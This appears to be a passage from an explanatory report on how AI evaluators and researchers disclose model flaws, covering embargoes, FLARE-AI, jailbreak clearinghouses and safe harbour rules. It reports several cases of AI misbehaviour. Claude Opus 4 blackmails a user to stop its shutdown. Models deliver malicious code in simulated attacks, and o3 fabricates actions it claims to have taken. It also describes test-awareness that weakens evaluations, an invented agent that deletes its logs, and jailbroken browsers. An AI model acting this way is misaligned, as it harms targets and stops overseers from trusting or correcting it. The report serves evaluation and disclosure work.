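Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated cyber challenges and tested eight models on them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Anthropic's later models did so far less often, with rates of 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. A rate of 0.3% implies roughly 300 runs. If Opus 5.5 had as many, its true rate could be as high as about 1% by the rule of three. The real bound is probably higher, because repeated runs of the same scenarios are not fully independent.

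The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs, though it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its good results are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, so Järviniemi and colleagues don't conclude that Anthropic had more or less fixed the flaw. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, usually stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate how often it would attack a target it believed was real.

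When a demonstration of a flaw stops working after a software patch, that confirms the patch worked. After retraining, the same result is therefore ambiguous, because the behaviour may be gone or the model may have become better at recognising demonstrations.

Modest improvements also take many runs to confirm. If retraining halved a 2% rate, an evaluator would need about 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A fall as large as the one in o3's covert actions, from 13% to 0.4%, would need only about 60. A small organisation may not be able to afford thousands of runs, and a developer who says the problem is "much reduced" may not have checked either.

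The developer may replace the model before the evaluator publishes. OpenAI notes that its study with Apollo Research predates GPT-5 and refers readers to separate results for the newer model. UK AISI has tested a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5, which may have differed from the version customers later used. If an evaluator publishes old results without the version and the test date, readers may blame the current model for something it no longer does. It is also a mistake to accept the developer's assurance that the new version is different. An evaluator who still has access can guard against both mistakes by rerunning part of the test on the current model. A long embargo makes the problem worse, because after 90 days the finding may describe a model that the developer no longer sells.

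### Disputes over what a finding shows

In May 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave each of several models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the user cancelled the shutdown. Most of the coverage did not make clear that the researchers had repeatedly tried to produce blackmail, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer that the team kept closing off milder options until the harmful one looked best, but that the model could always have accepted being replaced.

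Two months later, researchers at UK AISI criticised the wider literature on scheming, in which models secretly pursue aims their developers don't want. They wrote that many studies relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions (comparison runs that would rule out innocent explanations) and drew exaggerated conclusions. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, took this as proof that the tests were designed to grab headlines. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, objected that critics were lumping careful studies in with weak ones. The UK AISI researchers had praised the control condition in a study Greenblatt led, and had said that their criticisms didn't apply to every paper.

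Part of this disagreement is about whether a study shows what a model can do or what it tends to do. One transcript is enough to show that a model is capable of blackmail, and the developer may want to know that immediately. To claim that the model tends to blackmail people, a researcher needs to measure how often it does so across realistic situations and use controls to rule out simpler explanations, such as that it was following instructions. José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, told Transformer that the right questions are how likely the behaviour is, what makes it more likely and what mechanism produces it.

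The strength of the evidence affects who should hear about a finding first. A single alarming transcript is a good reason to contact the developer, who may be able to explain it, but a poor basis for a public claim about what the model is like. Sören Mindermann, another author of the blackmail study, agrees that machine-learning researchers need more training in experimental design, but thinks AI changes so quickly that faster and less rigorous exploration will remain necessary. If he is right, evaluators will keep producing early findings that deserve attention but are still uncertain, and they will have to label them clearly.

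### When users can act on a warning

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tested a pre-release version of o3 in 2025 and found evidence that it made up actions it claimed to have taken to reach an answer. In a related result, OpenAI reported that o3 gave false answers to 33% of the questions in an in-house test of knowledge about people, roughly double the rate of the earlier o1. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate.

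Customers soon encountered the problem too. thezvi's *o3 Is a Lying Liar* quotes one user, Peter Wildeford, who complained that the model tried to sneak fabricated information into email drafts. Users who knew about this tendency could check the model's account of its own work or use a different model when accuracy mattered, whereas Copilot's users had no such defence against EchoLeak.

Publication also gave attackers very little help, because a third party can't do much with a model's false claims to its user that it ran some code. OpenAI had no quick repair to make, so a 90-day embargo would mostly have left people trusting the model's account of its work for another 90 days.

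### Weighing a particular finding

An evaluator with a behavioural finding has to consider how severe the harm is, whether it is already happening, and whether the details would help an attacker. The evaluator also has to consider whether the developer can act soon, whether other companies' models do the same thing, and how likely the finding is to be wrong. These considerations can conflict, as two invented cases show.

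| | Coding agent that deletes its activity logs | Health chatbot that invents drug doses |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Companies lose the records they need to investigate faults | A patient could take a dangerous dose |
| Use to an attacker | High, because one kind of instruction reliably sets it off | Almost none |
| Harm under way | Little, with only a few trial customers | Yes, with 10,000 questions about doses a day |
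| What the developer can do | Remove the agent's permission to delete logs within days | Retrain over several months, or block dose questions in a day |
| Other models | Untested | Two rivals do the same |
| Risk of error | A judging model labelled the runs and nobody has checked | Pharmacists checked every answer |

The evaluator should tell the coding agent's developer first. Publishing the instruction would show attackers how to erase evidence of what they did, and the developer can remove the danger within days without retraining anything. The evaluator also needs someone to check the result, and the developer's engineers may be able to explain the deletions. Two weeks' notice would probably be enough. The trial customers could hear about it privately in the meantime.

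Publishing the chatbot's flaw immediately is defensible. If the chatbot invents 3% of doses, it gives about 300 wrong answers a day, or about 27,000 over a 90-day embargo. Users who know about the flaw can protect themselves by asking a pharmacist. A private report to one developer also wouldn't help the customers of the two rivals. A day's notice would still be reasonable, since the developer could use that day to block questions about doses. If the pharmacists hadn't checked the answers, the evaluator would have a good reason to wait until they had, because a false alarm could lead patients to ignore correct advice.

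Many evaluators will know less than this about their own findings. They may not know how many people use a product in a particular way, or what the developer could change quickly. The developer usually does know, which is a reason to ask before deciding, as long as the evaluator doesn't wait indefinitely for an answer.

### What evaluators have written down

The written guidance deals much more with what to share than with when to share it. ISED recommends openness by default and distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough information to understand the results without learning how to misuse the system. Trusted bodies, such as governments, can receive more sensitive material under controls. Developers may need detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, to improve their models. The guidance doesn't specify which audience to tell first or how long to wait before telling the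 others.

ISED's post accompanies the first best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), that document advises third-party evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and running the tests. Evaluators settle all of these matters before they have anything to disclose.

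METR (2026) describes its confidentiality policy, which sorts information into six levels and gives every unreleased model a codename. Staff may not use non-public information to comment on developers. They may make specific points, for instance that METR found one company's model better than another's at a certain kind of task, but should avoid sweeping judgements about a company except in official communications. The description includes no rule on when METR must tell a developer about a flaw.

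For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote a private report for each company before the public one. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. UK AISI made a similar arrangement with Anthropic for the October study. A few researchers on each side could analyse the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without sensitive information.

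### Favouritism and advance notice

Few written rules cover timing, so evaluators have a lot of discretion, which they can easily abuse. An evaluator might give a friendly company three months and a hostile one three days. Self-censorship may be the bigger risk, because organisations that rely on developers for access and uninvited researchers who fear a ban or a lawsuit both have a reason to decide that an embarrassing result needs more work. Outsiders can notice unequal treatment by comparing published reports, but they can't see the reports that evaluators withhold.

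Evaluators who judge flaws case by case could still publish their criteria in advance, record the date and reasons for each decision, and release that record once the finding is public. A rule that applies to every developer would prevent favouritism more reliably, but any single waiting period would be wrong for either the coding agent or the chatbot.

Giving a developer advance notice involves a similar trade-off. The developer can spot a misconfigured test or the wrong model version, and evaluators should want that check because a judging model can easily inflate a rate tenfold. But notice also gives the developer time to prepare its own account or argue for softer wording. METR (2026) partly addressed this problem by publishing two versions of its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, each with an appendix that explains the differences between them.

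The Mythos 5 study shows both effects. Cooperation gave UK AISI a second set of replays to compare with its own. It also made the two organisations' work harder to tell apart, and Kumari described the result as a joint review, although each had published its own analysis. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that in a separate incident at Anthropic, one of the company's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct, because the model's bad reasoning made it look acceptable. Both statements could be true, but someone who read only Anthropic's would be more reassured than the evidence justifies.

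A few days is usually enough for a developer to correct factual errors, and the evaluator can publish any remaining disagreement alongside the finding. Longer notice makes sense when the developer will use the time to protect someone, as with the coding agent. It is harder to justify if the developer only wants to prepare a response.

### Withholding the test itself

An evaluator can publish a finding promptly and still hold back parts of the test. One reason to do so is that published questions tend to end up in the training data of later models, which then do well because they have seen the questions. ISED suggests using the hidden part as a control. If a model does much better on the published part, it was probably trained on the published questions. But developers can also use those questions to generate similar ones for training, so ISED thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large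 proportion of the test to reduce the risk substantially.

The problem is worse for behavioural tests. A model trained on a well-known blackmail scenario may recognise a similar one and behave well for that reason. Its score would then improve even if it acts no differently outside the test.

A private report doesn't solve this, because the developer can train the model on any scenarios the evaluator sends, even without meaning to defeat the test. The evaluator could instead send the overall results and enough transcripts to explain the problem, and keep the remaining scenarios to test the retrained model.

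Withholding has a downside too, since other researchers can't replicate a test they haven't seen, and the critics of scheming research were already complaining about weak evidence. One option is to give the full material to a third party that neither built the model nor ran the test. For example, UK AISI is sharing the Mythos 5 transcripts with METR for an independent review.

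## The case for one reporting system for all flaws

An evaluator who treats security flaws and behavioural flaws differently has to classify a flaw before deciding whom to tell. Transluce, for instance, separates the two in its disclosure policy and handles only security vulnerabilities much as software researchers do. Some researchers think this is too early to sort flaws. They want evaluators to report biased decisions, unsafe answers and security bugs through the same process and let the recipients sort them.

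A single reporting system would help because finders often can't tell whether a flaw is a security flaw or a behavioural one. Cattell and colleagues point out that the seriousness of a prompt injection depends on the product around the model. It matters more in an assistant with access to email than in a basic chatbot that may hold nothing worth stealing, and an outsider may not know what the model can reach. There may also be nowhere to report a flaw that doesn't count as a security flaw. Reports of bias have mostly reached developers through social media, the press and lawsuits, after the harm was done. In *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), Avijit Ghosh, a co-author of Cattell and colleagues' paper, says that companies hold different standards on matters such as discrimination and psychological harm, so some problems go unrecognised.

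The proposal combines two ideas that don't depend on each other: a single process for every kind of flaw, and a single report that reaches every affected developer.

### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Cattell and colleagues proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure in 2024. Like coordinated disclosure in software, it starts with a private report and an embargo. A public list called Common Flaws and Exposures would catalogue AI flaws, as CVE does for software vulnerabilities.

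The main addition is a new standard for judging reports. CVE applies one definition of a vulnerability to every product, while Coordinated Flaw Disclosure would judge each report against the developer's own model card, a document that describes a model and its uses. In the card, the developer would state the system's intent (its purpose and how well it should perform) and its scope (its limits, including known problems the developer won't fix within a year). A report would have to show that the system's behaviour contradicts the card.

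One of the paper's examples is a malware detector whose card lists a 10% miss rate for malicious files. A single missed file is therefore not a flaw. Even 3 misses in 10 malicious files would be weak evidence of one, since a detector that met its stated rate would miss at least 3 about 7% of the time. But 30 misses in 100 would be a clear breach of that rate, unless the customer had picked out the hard cases.

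A developer could reject a report because the samples don't support it or are unrepresentative, or because it falls outside the card. The finder could then appeal to an independent panel, which could look at confidential data that the developer won't show the finder. Cattell and colleagues think AI needs such a panel more than ordinary software does. A researcher whose software bug report is rejected can publish a demonstration for other engineers to check, but with an AI flaw, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the model or the sample is biased. Once the developer or the panel accepts a report, the system would keep the samples and rerun them on later versions to check whether the flaw has returned.

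Developers write the standard themselves, which is the obvious weakness. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that the card for Mistral's base model was too sparse for the process to work, and a developer could avoid valid reports by promising very little. They propose a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once enough people adopt it, even if the developer never mentioned it, but they don't say how many people would be enough.

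### The DEF CON trial

In August 2024, a team tried the idea at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Over two days, 495 participants filed 200 reports on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, *To Err is AI*, 2024). Participants won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. The organisers had deliberately made claims in the model card that OLMo couldn't meet. Reviewers asked whether each flaw mattered, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the card.

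The software logged every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide the runs in which OLMo had behaved well. Even so, spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data.

Most of the reports were about getting past OLMo's safeguards. The reviewers sent most submissions back at the first stage, and the most common reason was that the participant had shown only one example of a known failure. The reviewers knew that jailbreaks sometimes worked against OLMo, so they wanted evidence of a systematic failure.

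During the first day they introduced two bounties, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants could produce jailbreaks in bulk, so by the end of the day the reviewers had stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer found both the original standard and this change frustrating. After several conversations with the reviewers, he learned to build a systematic case and finished with $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

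A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. The model card had implied that OLMo supported all common uses, so the reviewers changed it to rule out legal advice. The warning helps careful users, but the model stayed the same. If reports are judged against the model card, a developer can resolve them by changing the card to claim less for the model.

The reviewers also found that the event's setup connected OLMo to its safety filter more permissively than they had expected, which made jailbreaks easier. Participants could not have known this. McGregor and colleagues conclude that developers need to document the whole system, including its filters, because users never use the model alone.

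The trial was a weaker test of the appeals process. Cattell and colleagues had planned for independent experts to settle disputes. According to McGregor and colleagues, the judges came from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, its partner on OLMo's safety programme, while volunteers helped participants make their case. The Allen Institute had invited the criticism, so the trial provides little evidence of how a panel would handle a developer who wanted to suppress a report.

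### From a framework to a form

The next step was to build reporting channels that people could use outside a conference. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommended that each developer run a dedicated programme that let outsiders report flaws anonymously and stay in touch while the developer reproduced and fixed them. Many companies offered only an email address. Myers reports in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that the researchers also planned a prototype website and were talking with partners about piloting a central coordination body.

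The website launched as FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and AI incident databases. Three allow anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Only two include a question about whether the flaw is already public, although recipients said they needed to know this to decide what was urgent. The table compares six of the forms with FLARE-AI.

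| Form | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Vulnerabilities | No | 4 | 7 |
| OpenAI, content | Safety incidents | No | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| Anthropic | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google | Vulnerabilities | No | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 13 | 23–29 |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | No | 15 | 53 |
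| FLARE-AI | All flaws and incidents | Yes | 6 | 17–30 |

Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. The researchers wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted details such as the model version and how and in which country the reporter had accessed the model. FLARE-AI requires only six fields and shows most of the others only when relevant.

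A reporter first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system stops the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence can be a crime. The other two answers sort all remaining flaws into four types.

| | Someone with bad intent could use it | No bad intent involved |
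|---|---|---|
| Harm has occurred | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| No harm yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

EchoLeak would have been classed as a vulnerability, and a chatbot that invents drug doses would start as a hazard. The finder does not need to know the boundary between security and behaviour in either case. However, different reporters may answer the question about bad intent differently, because a determined person could exploit almost any flaw.

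At launch, FLARE-AI let people complete a form, download a report and see a list of suggested recipients, but it could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described the project as early-stage. Carnegie Mellon University explains how FLARE-AI connects to CERT/CC but gives no example of a real flaw reported that way. None of these sources gives the number of reports filed, and Longpre and colleagues leave the effect on reporting rates to future research. The consultation is good evidence that experts see a need for the system, but not that people will use it or that developers will fix more flaws as a result.

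### One flaw, several developers

In the week of the launch, the security company LayerX disclosed a flaw well suited to FLARE-AI. Knight reports that it affected several AI-powered browsers, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, and could lead a browser to ignore its safeguards and try to hack a website. LayerX says the companies have since fixed it.

With a fully working FLARE-AI, LayerX would have answered the opening questions and, assuming no harm had yet occurred, produced a vulnerability report. The report would have named the affected browsers, explained how to reproduce the problem and stated when LayerX planned to publish. FLARE-AI would then have suggested the browsers' developers and CERT/CC as recipients, and LayerX could have changed the list. Each recipient would have received a copy in a standard format its software could read. Zhu and colleagues estimate that notifying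 a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more.

CERT/CC's copy would have arrived in VINCE, the platform on which it handles vulnerabilities. Its staff would have reviewed the report and, if they confirmed the flaw, arranged disclosure with the affected companies. They could also have looked for the same weakness in products that LayerX hadn't tested. CERT/CC could then have issued CVE identifiers and public notes so that other companies building on the same technology would learn of it.

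FLARE-AI unifies how flaws are reported more than how they are handled afterwards. A report about a biased hiring model could still reach several developers and an incident database, but it would get less help than a report about a security vulnerability. FLARE-AI's routing rules send security vulnerabilities to CERT/CC, which can negotiate repairs and a publication date, and Longpre and colleagues name no equivalent body for bias.

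A single reporting system need not impose the same embargo on every flaw. FLARE-AI sets no embargo and has reporters state their own plans for publication. An evaluator can therefore use the same form to report an agent that deletes logs and a chatbot that invents doses, and still decide separately when to publish each flaw.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept only jailbreaks, submitted at any time of year by people whose identity it had checked. It would grade every jailbreak against one published standard, and outside specialists would judge whether the model's answers were really dangerous. Developers currently grade reports about their own models, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives developers a reason to play down how severe the flaws are.

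Next, the clearinghouse would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. It would also help developers share defences, for example by hosting data for training their filters. After the embargo, finders could publish their work and collect a bounty funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would publish figures on how many jailbreaks it received for each model, how severe they were and how long repairs took.

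FLARE-AI does none of the grading, paying or timekeeping, and it allows the anonymity that the clearinghouse would rule out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call FLARE-AI a first step towards their proposal, but the two projects support different parts of the case for a single system. The clearinghouse proposal supports having one body serve every developer, which makes good sense for a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, but it gives no reason to put jailbreaks and biased hiring decisions in the same queue.

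### Floods of weak reports

Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence PBC, told Knight that FLARE-AI could be useful but that schemes like it often have to manage a flood of reports, many of them not serious. Software bounties already have this problem. HackenProof, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency software, received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times as many as in December 2025 (Ng, 2026, *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*). Apple capped the number of reports each researcher could file after AI-generated accounts of imaginary bugs clogged its review. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* describes how the cap stopped an Italian start-up from reporting a flaw that could have given attackers full control of a Mac.

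A public form for reporting any AI flaw could attract many more reports than DEF CON did. If there were a billion users and one in a million filed a report each day, reviewers would receive 1,000 a day, ten times the rate at DEF CON. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review.

Bounty platforms have found some ways to screen reports. HackenProof says AI now sorts 70% of its submissions without human help. Immunefi warns researchers about duplicates before they submit, and HackerOne checks reporters' identities. One project makes researchers destroy a cryptocurrency token for each report they want considered for a bounty. The US government's Gold Eagle system will validate software reports and remove duplicates before they become cases in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

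These measures would only partly work for AI flaw reports. Identity checks and fees would deter the anonymous and casual reporters whom FLARE-AI is trying to attract. AI can often test a claimed software bug by running the code, but testing a claim about bias requires a fair sample and a judgement about what the model should have done. FLARE-AI also keeps no reports by default, so it has no archive to search for duplicates. Each recipient would have to find them separately, and a weak report sent to twelve organisations could waste time at all of them.

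### Ranking different harms

The people who receive reports have to decide which to handle first, and behavioural flaws have no accepted equivalent of CVSS, the standard system for scoring the severity of security flaws. The DEF CON reviewers found that whether an answer was harmful could depend on the user's purpose or on the culture, since the same content could be taboo in one culture and celebrated in another. Even under CVSS, EchoLeak received two quite different scores.

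Researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted pointed out that a single scale would also miss harms that are small for each person but large in total. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users may do little damage in one conversation but a lot across millions. FLARE-AI therefore has separate ratings for severity to individuals and to society. This gives recipients better information, but reporters choose the ratings, and the form has no rule for whether severe harm to ten people should outrank slight harm to a million.

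Supporters could reply that flaws don't all have to be ranked together. Once the opening questions have sorted the reports, a security team can rank vulnerabilities while another team ranks hazards. Developers have begun work on a common severity scale for jailbreaks, so shared measures may be feasible within one category. This reply is reasonable, but separate rankings bring back much of the split after intake, and a company that assigns staff only to security reports would leave the others unread.

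### Keeping unfixed flaws in one place

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. To reduce this risk, they let reporters create a report on their own computers and choose who receives it, and FLARE-AI keeps no copy. They also plan to send developers the full technical details but give incident databases only the public information.

The recipients still have to store the reports they receive. If each of twelve recipients independently had a 1% chance of leaking a report during an embargo, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11%. That risk may be worth accepting if all twelve have systems with the same flaw and can fix it, but it isn't if most of them only want the report for their records. The default list of recipients therefore matters a good deal.

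The jailbreak clearinghouse couldn't avoid the problem in the same way, because it would need the full details to grade a submission. CERT/CC has handled secret reports since 1988, which shows that a central body can earn enough trust to operate. But a collection of universal jailbreaks for weapons-related questions might be a more attractive target than most software bugs. The White House announced Gold Eagle in July 2026 without having explained how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

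### Developers who don't take part

FLARE-AI can't make anyone read the reports it delivers. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, and they cite a 2026 study by Piao and colleagues which found that many AI companies had no clearly defined disclosure channel. Gold Eagle has a similar limit despite its government backing, since SC Media describes it as a way to coordinate repairs, not order them.

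A report sent to several recipients doesn't depend on any one of them. A developer that ignores its copy can't stop CERT/CC from warning other companies or an incident database from publishing it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave make the same point about software, where no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely. Developers would then have a reason to take part, because they would hear about a flaw before their customers did. The pressure on developers is stronger for security flaws, which CERT/CC already handles, than for a bias report that no coordinator has checked.

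A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026 could strengthen it. Knight reports that the bill would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database. Ghosh and the other leaders of FLARE-AI expect this to let users compare AI systems and encourage developers to fix them. A federal database would also address Chowdhury's other concern, that reporting schemes need credible and authoritative organisations behind them. But the bill as Knight describes it deals with standards and records, so a developer could still leave a flaw unfixed and accept the bad publicity.

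## The case for the evaluator's freedom to publish

Bad publicity can push a developer to fix a flaw only if somebody is free to disclose it. Uninvited researchers are the obvious candidates, since they have signed no NDA. The main advocates of their freedom to publish accept that a researcher should usually warn the developer first and wait a while, but they object to arrangements that let the developer extend the wait indefinitely.

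### Why outsiders need to be able to publish

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but each sees only their own conversations. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with social media, where many posts are public. A chatbot could give worse advice to one group of users for a long time before any of them noticed, and an outsider would have to test it to discover the pattern. Testing usually requires an account, which the developer can cancel. The public therefore depends on each company to permit research into its own product.

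Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. A successful jailbreak therefore embarrasses the developer. Developers may also have a legal reason to play down findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits could deter a developer from documenting a risk, because an injured person might later use the record to prove negligence. A developer with that fear may prefer not to answer an evaluator's report.

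In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company would have had a much stronger reason to write back if it had expected him to publish on a fixed date. One unanswered email doesn't reveal its motive, though, and its safety team may have been overworked.

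Invited evaluators can't fully replace uninvited ones, because the developer chooses whom to invite. For *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) examined six developers and interviewed researchers. They concluded that control over access lets developers favour research that suits their own priorities or threatens their business less. Uninvited researchers can study questions that the developer doesn't want studied.

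It is hard to say how much research fear of reprisal has prevented. In their 2024 proposal, Longpre et al. draw on informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues to describe researchers who might pick milder topics, share results only with close contacts or delay publication. They admit that their sample leaves out anyone whom fear had stopped altogether, so it can't be used to estimate how often fear prevents research.

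### Bans, lawsuits and copyright

A developer's terms of service bind every user to its usage policy, so someone who tests whether a chatbot will write racist abuse breaks the same rule as someone who wants the abuse. The developer can close either account, often without giving a reason or hearing an appeal.

By early 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, but they describe one case in which Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted images. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses. Longpre and colleagues say that OpenAI often enforced its policy laxly, so a typical researcher testing its models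 may have run little risk. But a researcher can't know this in advance, and losing an account also stops any other work that depends on it. Some researchers avoided the problem by testing Meta's Llama models, which they could run on their own machines, but this means that the choice of which models to test depends on ease of access.

Researchers may also fear a lawsuit. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) lets a company sue over unauthorised access to its computers, although how this applies to attacks on a model is legally uncertain. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer seek criminal charges under the CFAA for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. Companies can still sue. The department also defined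 such research as work on "a security flaw or vulnerability", so someone testing for bias can't be sure the policy covers them.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. In the 2024 round, supporters asked for an exemption for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, it would have covered research on harmful outputs, including biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing content. These are mostly behavioural flaws.

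The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption. Under the standard in the Federal Register (2024), supporters must show that section 1201 itself is more likely than not to hinder lawful uses over the next three years. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, found that the problems came from companies' control over their platforms, so an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns" (quoted in Levy, *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*). This seems right for account bans, since a company can close an account whatever copyright law permits. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the decision was not a judgement on the policy behind the research (quoted in IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

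The refusal also helped researchers a little, because the Office clarified that the usual techniques of AI trustworthiness research do not violate section 1201, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. A new round is under way, and the timetable in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives supporters of new exemptions until 7 December 2026 to submit their evidence.

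### Safe harbour since 2024

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer would agree not to sue good-faith researchers under the CFAA or the copyright act, and would waive any terms of use that forbid their research. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and would reinstate any it suspended by mistake. Both promises would cover research into behaviour that the usage policy prohibits as well as conventional security flaws.

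In return, researchers would promptly report what they found, respect other people's privacy and keep the details of a vulnerability confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The proposal therefore puts conditions on the freedom to publish, but it limits how long researchers must stay silent and stops the developer from being the only judge of whether they acted in good faith.

A malicious user could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that a legal safe harbour would protect people based on their conduct, which a court could examine afterwards. Someone who misused the output or broke the disclosure rules would lose the protection. That works reasonably well for lawsuits, but a developer has to decide about an account before it knows how the user will behave. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or non-profits vouch for researchers, much as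 the University of Michigan does for access to Meta's social media data. An alternative is an independent appeals process for suspended accounts.

OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal. That June, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre took the idea to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024). Klyman, Longpre and colleagues found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) that there was still no major developer offering comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

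In January 2026, the bounty platform HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it authorises good-faith testing of model behaviour and safety bypasses, and agrees not to take legal action over that testing. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, new programmes get the older safe harbour for security research by default, but companies must choose to add the AI one. A company that adopts either should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, or withdraw the protection afterwards. Adopting the AI version doesn't change a programme's scope, so a company could promise not to sue over jailbreak research and still refuse to pay for it.

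| | Security flaws | Jailbreaks and behavioural flaws | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department policy, 2022 | Yes | Not mentioned | Federal criminal charges under the CFAA |
| HackerOne, security research | Yes | No | Legal action by companies that adopt it |
| HackerOne, AI research | No, unless the company adopts both | Yes | Legal action by companies that adopt it |
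| OpenAI's security bounty, November 2025 | Yes | Yes, although it pays for neither | Legal action by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's security bounty, May 2026 | Yes | Not mentioned | Legal action by Anthropic |

OpenAI's promise is broader than Anthropic's. In its security bounty rules, OpenAI tells researchers not to submit jailbreaks or fabricated answers, because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It directs researchers to a separate form for these issues but still extends the safe harbour to research on them. Anthropic's promise covers only research on vulnerabilities, and only if Anthropic decides, "in our sole determination", that the researcher acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues wanted to remove this kind of discretion. Anthropic also promises only that it will not take legal action, so a researcher could meet every condition and still lose their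 account.

### What the jailbreak bounties forbid

A safe harbour protects researchers during testing, but a bounty contract can still stop them from publishing. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outsiders for universal jailbreaks that get their models to answer a set of dangerous biological questions, and both require a non-disclosure agreement.

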